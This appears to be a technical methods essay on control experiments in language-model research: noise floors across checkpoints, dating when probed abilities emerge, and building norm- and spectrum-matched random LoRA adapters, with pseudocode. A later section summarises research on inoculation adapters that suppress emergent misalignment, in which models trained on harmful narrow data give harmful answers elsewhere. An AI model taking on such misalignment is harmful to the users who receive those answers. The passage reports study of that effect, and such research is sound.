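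A cosine of 0.99 between two checkpoints could therefore come from the choice of prompts alone. A cosine of 0.98 probably reflects some change in the model, but no more than happens in 1,814 steps of converged training, so it can't show that a particular stage of training altered the lens. Only values below 0.9735 could support that claim. Checkpoints much further apart need a separate floor, because aimless drift can accumulate.

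More prompts would reduce the sampling error but not the drift between checkpoints. If each estimate has a relative error e, the expected cosine between two independent estimates is about 1/(1 + e²), so a cosine of 0.9870 implies an error of about 11%. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of the method, found that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n prompts. Using 100 prompts would therefore halve the error and raise the cosine between two lenses for the same checkpoint to about 0.997.

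Both floors are single measurements, and the card does not specify whether they apply before or after subtracting v. This matters because the shared term makes every difference look smaller. Coding errors can also cause differences larger than the floors without looking like errors. When the author mistakenly recorded each block's input instead of its output, the result was the neighbouring layer's lens, which still had a cosine of 0.96 with a published lens for the right layer.

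### Series that start late

Many developers release no checkpoints from the first few hundred steps. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that this gap can also change the results for later checkpoints. They studied the unembedding, which has one row of weights per token, and fitted a single dictionary of features to the rows from 32 checkpoints. The dictionary works like an SAE, except that each feature keeps its identity across checkpoints while its strength can rise or fall.

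The share of features that appear strong early in training and then decay can depend on where the series of checkpoints starts. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features followed this pattern, while OLMo-2-7B had hardly any, but the Pythia series began at step 0 and the OLMo series at step 150. As a control, the researchers fitted a new dictionary to 32 Pythia-1B checkpoints from step 256 onwards, and the share fell to 0.02%. The difference between the two models may therefore come from the starting steps rather than from how the models develop.

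The share was still 25.4% when the researchers kept the original dictionary and truncated the curves to ignore everything before step 256. The early checkpoints must therefore have influenced which features the dictionary learned. The dictionary may have used some of its features to rebuild the nearly random early rows, and those features would weaken as the rows became organised.

The control explains why OLMo-2-7B lacks early-decaying features, but not why most of its features peaked late. In the late-start Pythia dictionary, 91% of features peaked at the first checkpoint and did not later fall below half their peak. The share of early-decaying features also depends heavily on the dictionary's settings. It ranged from about 7% to 46% in Pythia-160M, so even a series that includes step 0 does not give a single figure.

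Several model families lack checkpoints from early in training. According to He and colleagues, Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000, TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. To compare two families fairly, researchers should use only the range of training that both cover and refit the analysis on that range for each family.

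If the step 0 checkpoint is missing, a fresh random model can sometimes replace it. It gives a reasonable starting level for a probe, because the researcher fits a new probe to each checkpoint anyway. It doesn't work for an analysis that follows the same token or weight from one checkpoint to the next, because the later checkpoints were not trained from its weights.

### One starting point, many draws or many runs

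A run's own step-0 checkpoint is the best baseline for measuring how far that run has moved. For example, He et al. used probes to test whether the unembedding rows of Pythia-160M separate 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. The smallest categories had about 20 tokens, with only about seven in the test set, so chance alone could shift the accuracy by about nine points. But every checkpoint was tested on the same tokens, and the weights barely change in the first few steps. Subtracting the step-0 accuracy from that of an early checkpoint therefore removes most of the chance variation.

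This advantage fades as the weights move away from their starting values. A step-0 checkpoint is also only one random initialisation, whereas a set of fresh random models shows how much untrained networks vary. Even if a trained model scores above nearly all of them, the claim still concerns only one training run.

Fresh draws can also show whether the zero point depends on the initialiser. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested this for a method that pairs up weight matrices from the same block. On small residual networks with 24 blocks, accuracy before training was at most 2.1% under all seven initialisers, so the zero point was stable. After training, accuracy was 94% to 100% for six of them but 13% for the seventh, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Testing more untrained models would not have revealed this difference.

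Claims about what a training recipe generally produces need repeated runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine new runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this makes ten runs per size, all with checkpoints saved from step 0 onwards. Accuracy on the easier benchmarks and on probes for grammar and meaning began to improve at around step 1,000 across sizes and seeds, so this timing does not depend on a single run.

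Two of the ten repeated runs with 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their loss and unusual final accuracy. A researcher who had only one of those two could not have known that it was atypical. Even ordinary runs gave different answers to individual questions. By the end of training, agreement between seeds was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Each new seed in PolyPythias changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so the runs can't show which of the two causes a difference. The ten step-0 checkpoints at each size still provide a ready-made set of random models from the developers' own initialiser.

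### Dating an onset

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, to date the onset of several abilities. Linear probes had to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The onset was the first checkpoint where the probe's accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70.

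| What the probe detects | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Grammatical errors | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

The last column shows results for a classifier that uses word frequencies and no network. Onset is earlier on tests where this classifier does better, so the order of onsets may reflect how easy each test is as much as how the model develops. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and does not base the main claim on the order.

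A test with a high starting score also reaches a fixed threshold more easily. The probe for morally loaded words scored 0.586 at step 0, so it needed to gain only 11 points to reach the threshold. He and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring gains from step 0. They define a category's onset as the first of three successive checkpoints at which accuracy is at least five points above its step-0 value and at least 0.55.

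The step-0 result of 0.586 may be too low. Word frequencies alone gave 0.86 on the same sentence pairs, and random layers preserve much of that information. The probes were trained for 50 passes through the data on unstandardised activations. If untrained activations are small, the probe may not have finished fitting, and part of the rise over the first 1,000 steps would then come from larger activations. Repeating the step-0 probe on standardised activations would show whether this happened.

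Other step-0 scores overstate the untrained model's accuracy. For six separate kinds of moral content, the best layer scored between 62.5% and 75% before training, but on only 16 test examples. Random guessing gets at least 11 of 16 right about one time in ten, and taking the best of 16 layers makes such a score much more likely.

Reblitz-Richardson's stronger evidence comes from a harder test of moral meaning in context. The probe was trained on three types of sentence pair and had to classify a fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words. At step 0 it scored 0.55, close to chance, while the word-frequency classifier scored about 0.60. The probe passed the classifier's score by step 2,000 and 0.70 by step 3,000, then levelled off near 0.82 at about step 9,000. The onset of the same ability could therefore be placed at step 2,000, 3,000 or, on the original test, 5,000. The last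 figure is an average over four random splits of the data, which gave onsets from 4,000 to 7,000. A reported onset should therefore include the rule used to define it, the spread across splits and the interval between checkpoints. In this series, an onset reported at step 1,000 could have happened at any point after step 0.

Dates also depend on where in the network the researcher looks. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues found that a probe could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice of verb form was still at chance. The information was in the layers before the unembedding could use it. The researchers then trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. A higher rate closed the gap sooner, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. A date based on a model's outputs may therefore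 record when the unembedding became able to use information the layers already contained. The tool's flexibility also affects the date, since the alignment maps with more layers succeeded at earlier checkpoints.

### Drift caused by size

Probe accuracy in OLMo-2 1B hardly changed after step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise could be added to the activations before a probe's accuracy fell below 0.6. The average tolerated noise dropped from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, mainly because the activations had become smaller rather than because the representation had become more fragile. When the noise was scaled to the size of each layer's activations at each checkpoint, the average changed little, from 13.8 to 15.0.

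These results suggest that activation size changed between checkpoints, since the unscaled figure fell in early, middle and late layers and scaling removed the overall decline. Reblitz-Richardson, however, recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within a layer, including those between checkpoints, on the grounds that activation size is constant there.

Weights do not always grow during training. *MuonGS* (2026) compares variants of the Muon optimiser over 20,000 steps. The weight norm grew considerably without weight decay, rose and then fell with it, and stayed constant by design in a third variant. A correction that assumes steady growth would be wrong for the last two.

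Rescaling is the simplest remedy. Reblitz-Richardson divided by the size of the activations, and He and colleagues centred and rescaled the unembedding at every checkpoint before fitting their dictionary. Rescaling corrects the units of a measure, but not the effects of larger weights on the computation.

A fuller control would re-randomise every checkpoint, using the mean and variance of each matrix at that point in training. This proposal extrapolates from single-checkpoint versions of the method, and no published study appears to have tried it on a series. Suppose a measure rises from 0.50 to 0.70 over training, while the re-randomised copies rise from 0.50 to 0.62. Weight size alone could then produce 0.12 of the 0.20 increase, and only the remaining 0.08 could support a claim about learned structure. If the copies stayed at 0.50, the growth of the weights alone could not explain the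 rise.

The control requires no new training, only several random copies of each checkpoint and a new fit of the analysis to each copy. Matching the weight norms does not guarantee matching activation sizes, so researchers would also need to plot activation size for both series and rescale the activations where the two differ. Training also determines the size of each matrix, so a rise that also appears in the copies may still result from training, but it would not be evidence that the model had learned the mechanism in question.

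## Building an untrained adapter of matched size

By default, a newly created LoRA adapter has no effect on the model, so it cannot serve as the untrained control. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to the adapter library PEFT, says that matrix A starts with random numbers drawn by Kaiming-uniform initialisation and matrix B starts with zeros. The adapter changes the model's weights by the product of these matrices, which is zero, so comparing it with the base model would only compare the base model with itself.

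PEFT's `init_lora_weights=False` setting avoids this by giving random values to both A and B, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*. Hugging Face advises using it only for debugging and testing, but building a control is one of the few good reasons to use it.

Some of the other settings look like solutions but are not. The "gaussian" option changes only how A is drawn and leaves B at zero. PiSSA, another option, fills both factors with the largest singular values and vectors of the pretrained matrix, but it also subtracts their product from the frozen weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, write the layer for non-zero starting values A₀ and B₀ as

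Wx + s(BA − B₀A₀)x

where s is the scaling factor, usually α/r. Before training the two products cancel, so the model again behaves exactly like the base model. If the trained adapter in a study began this way, the change that a control has to match is s(BA − B₀A₀), which can have a rank of up to 2r.

Whatever the settings, it takes a minute to run the base model and the control on a few prompts and check that their next-token scores differ.

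### Why both factors have to be random

Training B while A stays random is a working fine-tuning method, so an adapter made this way is not untrained. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, froze A at random values, trained only B, and got results close to those of ordinary LoRA with about half the trainable parameters. *SEQR* (2025), a paper on choosing among several adapters, also reports similar performance with frozen A matrices.

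The adapter's matrix A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and its matrix B turns those numbers into a change in the output. If the input is redundant, a frozen random A may keep enough information for B to use. Freezing B at random values is much more restrictive, because every change to the output must lie in a fixed random subspace. With r = 16 and an output of 4,096 dimensions, that subspace contains on average 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of the squared length of any particular change the task requires.

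Zhu and colleagues also compared the A and B matrices of trained adapters for RoBERTa, an older language model. The B matrices were similar across adapters for the same task, even when the adapters started from different seeds, but differed between tasks. The similarity of the A matrices depended on whether they had the same starting values and hardly at all on the task. Much of a trained A matrix is therefore still its random initialisation, and most of what the adapter learned is in B.

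An intermediate control that keeps the trained A and draws a new B may also be useful. It uses the same combinations of the input as the trained adapter but makes random changes to the output. The reverse, a trained B with a new A, is a poor untrained control because it keeps the learned output directions, which can matter a great deal. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) fitted vectors that were the same for every prompt and added them to the activations of image generators. These vectors reproduced 90% to 96% of the gain in reward that six models had obtained from reinforcement learning.

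### Matching rank, modules and parameter count

The untrained adapter needs at least the same rank as the trained one and must be applied to the same weight matrices, which gives it the same number of parameters. The easiest way to match these settings is to load the trained adapter's configuration file and draw new factors.

The `use_rslora` and `modules_to_save` entries in that file affect how the control should be built. PEFT normally multiplies BA by α/r, but with `use_rslora` on it multiplies by α/√r. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used this setting in *Inoculation Adapters* with rank 32 and α = 16, so their factor was 2.83 instead of 0.5. If the control used α/r, its update would be too small by a factor of 5.7. `modules_to_save` lists parts of the model, such as an output layer, that were trained in full and stored with the adapter. A random adapter has nothing that corresponds to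 them, so the researcher has to restore their pretrained values in the control and report having done so. Any difference in behaviour between the trained model and the control may then come from those parts and not from the adapter.

Giving the untrained adapter as many parameters as the trained one rules out extra parameters alone as the explanation for a result. It doesn't control for the size of the weight change, which can differ enormously between the two adapters when the untrained one uses PEFT's random initialisation setting.

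### Matching the norm

The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For example, an untrained adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix might have a rank of 16, a scaling factor of 2, and both factor matrices drawn by PyTorch's default rule for linear layers. Each entry is then uniformly distributed between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, so its variance is 1/(3n).

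- A takes 4,096 inputs, so its entries have variance 1/12,288.
- B takes 16 inputs, so its entries have variance 1/48.
- Each entry of BA is a sum of 16 products, with variance 16 × 1/48 × 1/12,288 = 1/36,864.
- BA has 4,096² entries, so its expected squared norm is 4,096²/36,864 = 4,096/9, or about 455.

The third step uses a rule from Zhang and colleagues. If the entries of B and A are independent with a mean of zero, the average squared entry of BA is r times the product of the average squared entries of B and A. Under PyTorch's initialisation rule, the rank and the input width cancel, so the expected squared norm of BA is always one ninth of the output width.

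The norm of BA is therefore about 21.3, and that of the scaled update is about 42.7. A pretrained matrix of this shape whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 has a norm of about 82. The untrained adapter's update would be about half as large as the weights it changes, which would probably wreck the model. If the trained update has a norm of 1.5, multiplying the random update by 1.5/42.7, or about 0.035, gives it the same norm.

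Only one factor should be multiplied by 0.035, because scaling both A and B would multiply their product by 0.0012. A related mistake is to match the norm of the factors, taken as one long list of numbers, instead of the norm of their product. In the example, if training has barely moved A from its starting values, B needs a norm of about 1.3 for the scaled update to have a norm of 1.5, and all the trained factors together have a norm of about 2.65. The random factors together have a norm of 37, nearly all of it in B. Shrinking both random factors until they match the trained total leaves an update with a norm of only 0.22, about seven times too small. When a paper reports that a random adapter had "the same L2 norm" as the trained one, readers should check whether that means the norm of the factors or of their product.

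Two results from outside the study of controls show why size needs to be held fixed. Initialising LoRA with singular vectors, as in PiSSA, speeds up training, and researchers had attributed this to the pretrained knowledge in those vectors. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with an arbitrary fixed set of sine waves, scaled to similar magnitudes, and did as well or better. They conclude that the benefit came essentially from larger weight updates. Meral and colleagues compared their fitted vectors with a simple average of the activation changes caused by reinforcement learning, and found that size mattered in one task and direction in another. The average gave an image-preference gain of 0.95, against 1.42 for the fitted vectors. Rescaling it to the fitted vectors' norms raised its gain to 1.23, closing more than half of the gap. For rendering text in images, however, the fitted vectors kept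 96% of their gain after the researchers removed the component along the average.

The norm has to match in each weight matrix, because a single total can hide large differences between layers. Suppose a trained adapter changes 32 matrices, eight with a norm of 3 and the rest with a norm of 0.5. A control with a norm of 1.56 in every matrix has the same total norm, but its norm is about half the trained adapter's in those eight matrices and about three times as large in the other 24. If the layers that matter for the behaviour are among the eight, the control is too easy to beat.

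### Matching the singular values

Two updates with the same norm can act very differently on a layer. A singular value decomposition splits an update into at most r parts,

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that much of the direction uᵢ to the output. Meral and colleagues describe an adapter with one such part as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so adapters with the same norm can still differ in how evenly that total is spread across their parts.

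In a random update, the 16 nonzero singular values are nearly equal. The 16 rows of A are nearly at right angles to one another, as are the 16 columns of B, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions almost always are. After the update is rescaled to a norm of 1.5, the singular values are all close to 1.5/√16 = 0.375 and range from roughly 0.34 to 0.41.

Trained adapters can be much more concentrated. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, trained rank-16 adapters on an image-generating model to detect flaws such as folds and pen marks in microscope slides of tissue. They calculated the singular values for 24 trained models with 224 adapted matrices each. In the median case, two singular values accounted for 90% of the squared norm. They also report the participation ratio,

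(Σᵢ σᵢ²)² / Σᵢ σᵢ⁴

which is 16 if 16 singular values are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero. Its mean was between 2.01 and 2.15. Although the adapters had room for 16 directions, they were using about two.

If a trained update has a norm of 1.5 and two equal singular values account for 90% of its squared norm, each of those values is √(0.9 × 2.25/2), or about 1.0.

| Update | Frobenius norm | Largest singular value | Participation ratio |
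|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as drawn | 42.7 | about 11.6 | about 16 |
| Random, rescaled | 1.5 | about 0.41 | about 16 |
| Trained, 90% in two values | 1.5 | about 1.0 | about 2.5 |

The trained update can therefore push an activation about two and a half times as far as the norm-matched random update can, when the input points in the right direction. If only the trained adapter changes the model's behaviour, the reason could be that one strong push crosses a threshold that 16 weak ones do not reach, regardless of the strong push's direction.

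The remedy is to keep the trained singular values and replace only the directions. The researcher draws two random matrices, with d rows and k rows and r columns each, orthogonalises their columns to get U and V, and sets

ΔW = U diag(σ₁, …, σᵣ) Vᵀ

The resulting adapter has the same rank, norm and singular values as the trained update, but none of its directions. Matching the singular values takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to match only the norm. The evidence that updates are strongly concentrated in a few directions comes from a single study of an image model, trained for only 1,000 steps at a low learning rate. Adapters for language models may spread over more directions after longer training, but this hardly matters in practice because the method copies whatever singular values the trained adapter has.

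How the update's directions line up with the model's activations remains uncontrolled. Real activations are spread unevenly across directions, and training favours input directions along which they vary. In the extreme case where every input points the same way, a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions captures 1/4,096 of the input's squared length on average. Training B can find the best combination of the 16 rows of A, which captures 16/4,096 even if A is still entirely random. The trained update then changes the output four times as much as a random one with the same singular values. The difference is larger if training has also moved A towards the input.

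### Matching the effect on the model

The most demanding kind of match compares the adapters' effects when the model runs. One method measures the average size of the change in a layer's output, ‖ΔWx‖, on neutral text such as encyclopaedia articles, and rescales the random update in each matrix to match the trained adapter's average. For fixed inputs, this takes a single multiplication per matrix. Another method compares the next-token probabilities of the adapted and base models, usually by their KL divergence, and rescales the whole random adapter until its divergence equals that of the trained one. This requires a short search. The divergence is zero without the adapter and can never be negative, so for small updates it grows with the square of the scale, which provides a good first guess. If the trained adapter has a divergence of 0.018 nats and the control 0.002, the control needs to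 be about three times as large.

Activation sizes have to be measured on the same text for both adapters, because they can differ for reasons unrelated to the text's subject. *SEQR* found that, among adapters sharing one frozen A, the adapter for the DBpedia dataset produced the largest average activations on every dataset tried. The researchers had to standardise each adapter's activation norms before comparing them.

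*Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) shows that matching controls by norm or by effect can lead to different conclusions. It proposes a way to adjust an adapter's singular values after training, and compares the adjusted adapters with several controls of matched strength on 18 checkpoints. Against controls with the same Frobenius norm, the method scored 1.44 percentage points higher on the target task, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 2.44. But those controls had a median of 2.88 times as much "functional energy", the paper's measure of how strongly an update acts. Against controls matched on that energy, the method had no advantage, scoring 0.62 points lower, with an interval of −1.64 to 0.25 for the difference. All of these controls were versions of trained adapters. A random adapter has no learned directions, and its effect may differ even more from the trained adapter's at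 the same norm.

Matching the two adapters only by how much they change the model's outputs is risky, because that change may be part of the claim being tested. Suppose a study claims that an adapter reduces refusals, and the researcher matches the adapters by their divergence on harmful requests. The control then has to change the model's answers to those requests as much as the trained adapter does, and it will probably stop the model refusing some of them. Matching would therefore reproduce part of the claimed effect in the control. Using neutral text avoids this, but a trained adapter with a narrow effect may hardly change the model's outputs on encyclopaedia articles, so a control matched on them will be weak everywhere.

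A random adapter may also need a very large norm to match the effect of a trained one. In the example above, the control's norm would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and a change of that size may damage the model in ways that a smaller, better-aimed change does not. The researcher can also make the control somewhat stronger or weaker through the choice of text and divergence measure. It seems best to treat the control with matched singular values as the main one, fix the neutral text in advance, and report an effect-matched control alongside it, with its norm. If the two controls give different answers, readers should know that the result depends on what "the same size" means.

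### Pseudocode

The following procedure draws one random control with the same singular values as the trained adapter. It computes the singular values of BA from two r by r matrices, so it never forms the full d by k matrix.

```
for each adapted matrix, with trained factors B, A and scale s:
    # s is alpha/r, or alpha/sqrt(r) with rsLoRA
    _, R1 = qr(B)
    _, R2 = qr(transpose(A))
    sigma = s * singular_values(R1 @ transpose(R2))

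    U, _ = qr(normal(d, r))        # new draw for every matrix
    V, _ = qr(normal(k, r))
    root  = sqrt(sigma / s)
    B_new = U * root               # scales each column
    A_new = transpose(V * root)

    check: norm(s * B_new @ A_new) equals norm(sigma)
load all B_new, A_new into an adapter with the trained configuration
check: outputs differ from those of the base model
```

The simpler norm-matched version draws A and B at random, then multiplies B by the trained norm divided by s‖BA‖. Here too, there is no need to compute the full product, because ‖BA‖² is the sum of the entries of the elementwise product of BᵀB and AAᵀ. For an adapter that starts at a nonzero B₀A₀, the singular values have to come from BA − B₀A₀, and if more than r of them are nonzero, the control needs a correspondingly higher rank.

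### Rounding when the adapter is merged

Researchers often merge an adapter into the model by adding its update to the frozen weights once, so the model runs at its usual speed. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 is lost when the sum is rounded.

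An update with a norm of 1.5 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has entries of about 0.00037, which mostly survive rounding. For weights near 0.02, rounding adds an error with a norm of about 0.14, or a tenth of the update's norm. If the update's norm is 0.2, typical entries are only 0.00005, and rounding removes about four in five of them. Rounding may also remove more of one adapter than of another with the same norm. A trained update may have some large entries that survive, whereas a random one is spread evenly over the matrix. The control would then be weaker than the trained adapter after rounding, even though their norms matched beforehand.

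Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that merging trained adapters into a model's weights could weaken their effect. The adapters were meant to stop models from following misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. Before looking at the results, they required the merged and unmerged versions to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and to differ by no more than 0.02 on each of three headline rates. Of 51 checkpoints, 48 failed. Most of the differences in the headline rates were small, but one training method clearly lost some of its effect. Merging made the Gemma models trained with that method follow unfamiliar kinds of hint more often, raising the rate by 0.059. Gupta and colleagues suggest that bf16 had rounded away this method's small, spread-out update, and they reran nearly all of their analyses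 with unmerged adapters.

It is safest to leave both adapters unmerged. If speed requires merging, the sum should be kept in 32-bit precision. Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights and recalculating the norm of the difference shows how much of each update is left.

### One draw, and distances between seeds

A single random adapter is not a sufficient control, because its behaviour depends on where its random directions happen to point. Other draws can behave differently even when their weights are similar by summary measures such as the norm. In the worked example, the norm varies by only about a quarter of one per cent between draws before any rescaling.

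*Mostly Reading* (2026) shows how far single draws can mislead, although its baseline uses randomly chosen trained adapters rather than untrained ones. The paper trains each adapter on one document and compares these adapters with a randomly chosen one from outside the collection. Single draws scored between 0.57 and 1.19 times as much as the adapters trained on the right documents, so the researchers averaged five draws per collection. In one setting, a single draw happened to be as good as the right adapters, and using it alone would have removed the statistical support for one of the paper's comparisons.

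It is also useful to train the adapter with several seeds, but the distance between the resulting weights is a misleading measure of noise. Moutselos and Maglogiannis measured the distance between two updates as the norm of their difference divided by the geometric mean of their norms. Adapters trained on the same images with different seeds were 1.08 to 1.10 apart, while adapters trained on different images with the same seed were 0.21 to 0.39 apart. But changing how the images were selected cut the rate of false alarms on clean slides from 0.103 to 0.016, while two seeds with the better selection gave similar rates of 0.016 and 0.012. Using the distance between seeds as the noise floor would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the training images made no difference.

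This happens because each seed draws a different random A. Training barely changes A, and B adapts to it, so two adapters can do the same thing with very different weights. Moutselos and Maglogiannis overstate the difference when they call the updates from different seeds nearly orthogonal. By their measure, orthogonal updates of equal norm would be √2, or about 1.41, apart, and a distance of 1.09 implies a cosine similarity of about 0.4. Their warning still holds, because distance failed to track function even between adapters with the same seed. Removing pictures with pen marks from the training set moved the weights by 0.26 and left false alarms unchanged, while a later change of selection method moved the weights by 0.22 and nearly halved the false alarms.

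One recommendation is to compare adapters by what they do to the same inputs. On sparse tissue with large clear spaces, which the original selection had left out, the better training set lowered the model's error by 0.039, while the difference between seeds was 0.005 to 0.006. An untrained adapter should be compared in the same way. Its weights will be far from those of any trained adapter, but two trained adapters that behave identically will also have weights that are far apart, so the distance between weights doesn't show whether behaviour differs.

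## What adapter controls have caught and cleared

A trained adapter can change a model's behaviour for four reasons: any change to the weights disturbs the model, any training gives an adapter a coherent effect, the format of the examples teaches a habit, and their content teaches something specific. Most papers make a claim about the fourth, but an untrained adapter tests only for the first. Testing for the others requires wrong-target adapters that increasingly resemble the real one: one trained on an unrelated task, one trained in the same format on different content, and one trained on the same examples with the targets scrambled or reversed.

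### Inoculation adapters: a random control and an unrelated one

Riché and colleagues used a random adapter and an unrelated one to test a method for fine-tuning on data that teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one of their nine setups, the data are dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait is answering in French, and the unwanted one is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful material on a narrow topic starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

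The researchers first train an inoculation adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait. In this setup, the data are 5,000 ordinary chat exchanges whose answers a language model rewrote to be flagrantly misaligned. The researchers then freeze this adapter, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the French sports advice. After training, they discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second. Because the frozen adapter already supplies the misalignment, learning it again in the second adapter should reduce the loss less. In most setups, the loss did start lower with the inoculation adapter attached.

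Averaged over the nine setups, the method strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but it also kept less of the wanted trait than some alternatives did. This result alone does not show that the content of the frozen adapter matters. If ΔI is the frozen adapter's update and ΔT the second adapter's, a layer computes

Wx + ΔI x + ΔT x

during training and

Wx + ΔT x

afterwards. The second adapter therefore learns inside a network that no longer exists when the model is used. Any frozen addition might interfere with learning, or leave the second adapter poorly suited to the model once the addition is gone, and either problem could weaken the unwanted trait.

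To test this, Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation adapter with random weights rescaled to the same norm and repeated the training. In all nine setups, the outcome was similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data, so frozen random weights of this size do not protect a model from learning the unwanted trait. The setups use six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and therefore at least six different random adapters.

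It is less clear how strongly the random adapter disturbed the model, because "the same L2 norm" may refer to the factor matrices and not to their product. A simple check would be to compare the loss with and without the adapter at the start of training. If the loss hardly changed, the control was probably too weak to show what a disturbance can do.

The random adapter also leaves a second explanation open. A trained adapter pushes activations in a few consistent directions, and the second adapter could learn traits that appear only when that push is present. Removing the inoculation adapter would then hide the traits, whatever it had been trained on. Riché and colleagues had reason to suspect this because earlier work had found that a model trained with a fixed prompt can likewise learn to show a behaviour mainly when the prompt is present. A random adapter has no coherent effect on the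 model's answers, so it is a poor test of this explanation.

The second control was therefore a frozen adapter trained on an unrelated trait. For example, when the unwanted trait was writing in capitals, the researchers used an adapter trained for misalignment, and when it was misalignment from bad financial advice, they used one trained to write in capitals. In several setups, the unrelated adapter reduced the unwanted trait compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but on average it was significantly less effective than the matching adapter. It also weakened the wanted trait. The researchers interpret this as a possible sign that the model had tied both traits to the adapter's presence.

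Because the unrelated adapter has a partial effect, the right adapter's content can explain less of the method's success. Suppose suppression is scored from 0, where the unwanted trait is as strong as after ordinary fine-tuning, to 1, where it is as weak as before any fine-tuning. If the right adapter scored 0.8, the unrelated one 0.3 and the random one 0 (invented figures), a researcher using only the random control would attribute the full 0.8 to the inoculated trait. Comparing with the unrelated adapter would reduce that to 0.5. The general effect also weakens the wanted trait, so it might explain part of the method's harm to that trait.

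An unrelated adapter differs from the right one in more than its trait, because the training texts can look quite different. A closer control would be an adapter trained on the same chat exchanges, rewritten by the same model without the unwanted trait. This could matter because one of the setups used a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so an inoculation adapter trained on chat answers would have learned instruction-following along with the trait. The researchers avoided this by first training a temporary adapter for instruction-following.

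They did test the choice of source text in another way, by training a second version of the inoculation adapter in six setups on the same user messages as the mixed data. This version did not suppress the unwanted trait significantly more than the original, so the method does not seem to require the adapter's training messages to closely match those in the mixed data.

### Random copies of an image model's adapters

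Meral and colleagues used random adapters to test their method of fitting constant vectors. They had fitted the vectors to make the frozen model's predictions match the tuned model's, and the vectors reproduced 90% to 96% of the reward gain from reinforcement learning. If constant vectors could reproduce almost any small weight change equally well, the fit would reveal nothing about reinforcement learning.

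A simpler control first showed that the vectors' directions matter. The fitted vectors raised an image-preference score by 1.4 points, while random vectors with the same norms lowered it by 4.7, so the control clearly disturbed the model.

To answer the objection, the researchers made random copies of two trained adapters, one tuned for image preference and one for rendering text. Each copy kept the trained A matrices but had random B matrices. The random matrices had to have 4.5 times the norm of the trained ones to bring the copies' effect on the model's predictions near that of the originals. The match was close for image preference, at 0.96 times the original effect on the squared-error loss, but looser for text rendering, at 1.59 times. They then fitted constant vectors to each copy by the same method.

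| Adapter | Loss removed by constant vectors, trained adapter | Same, random copy |
|---|---|---|
| Image preference | 86.5% | 44.0% |
| Text rendering | 68.8% | 32.6% |

The vectors matched the trained changes about twice as well as the random ones, so the objection fails in its strong form. But constants still reproduced a third or more of a change that nobody had trained for any purpose. The likely reason is that activations have a large component in common. If z is a token's activation and m is the average of Az over tokens, the adapter adds

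BAz = Bm + B(Az − m)

and the first term is the same for every token. When B is random, the expected share of the squared change that is constant is ‖m‖² divided by the average of ‖Az‖², regardless of what the adapter was meant to do. Some of the fit to the trained adapters probably has the same source.

The comparison is cleaner for image preference than for text rendering, where the random copy had a larger effect and may therefore have been harder to match. Each fit used one training seed. The control also does not directly test the 90% to 96% figure, which is a share of reward, because the random copies had no reward gain to recover.

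Adapters trained for another purpose provide a closer test of that figure. Meral and colleagues fitted constant vectors to adapters that had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on a few images to draw a new subject. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people and 73% to 95% for four other subjects. So constant vectors can recover most of a gain after supervised fine-tuning as well as after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training differed when the vectors were compared with a small adapter that had the same number of parameters. The small adapter recovered more than the vectors after supervised fine-tuning, but it had no detectable advantage in any of seven comparisons after reinforcement learning.

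### Same format, different document

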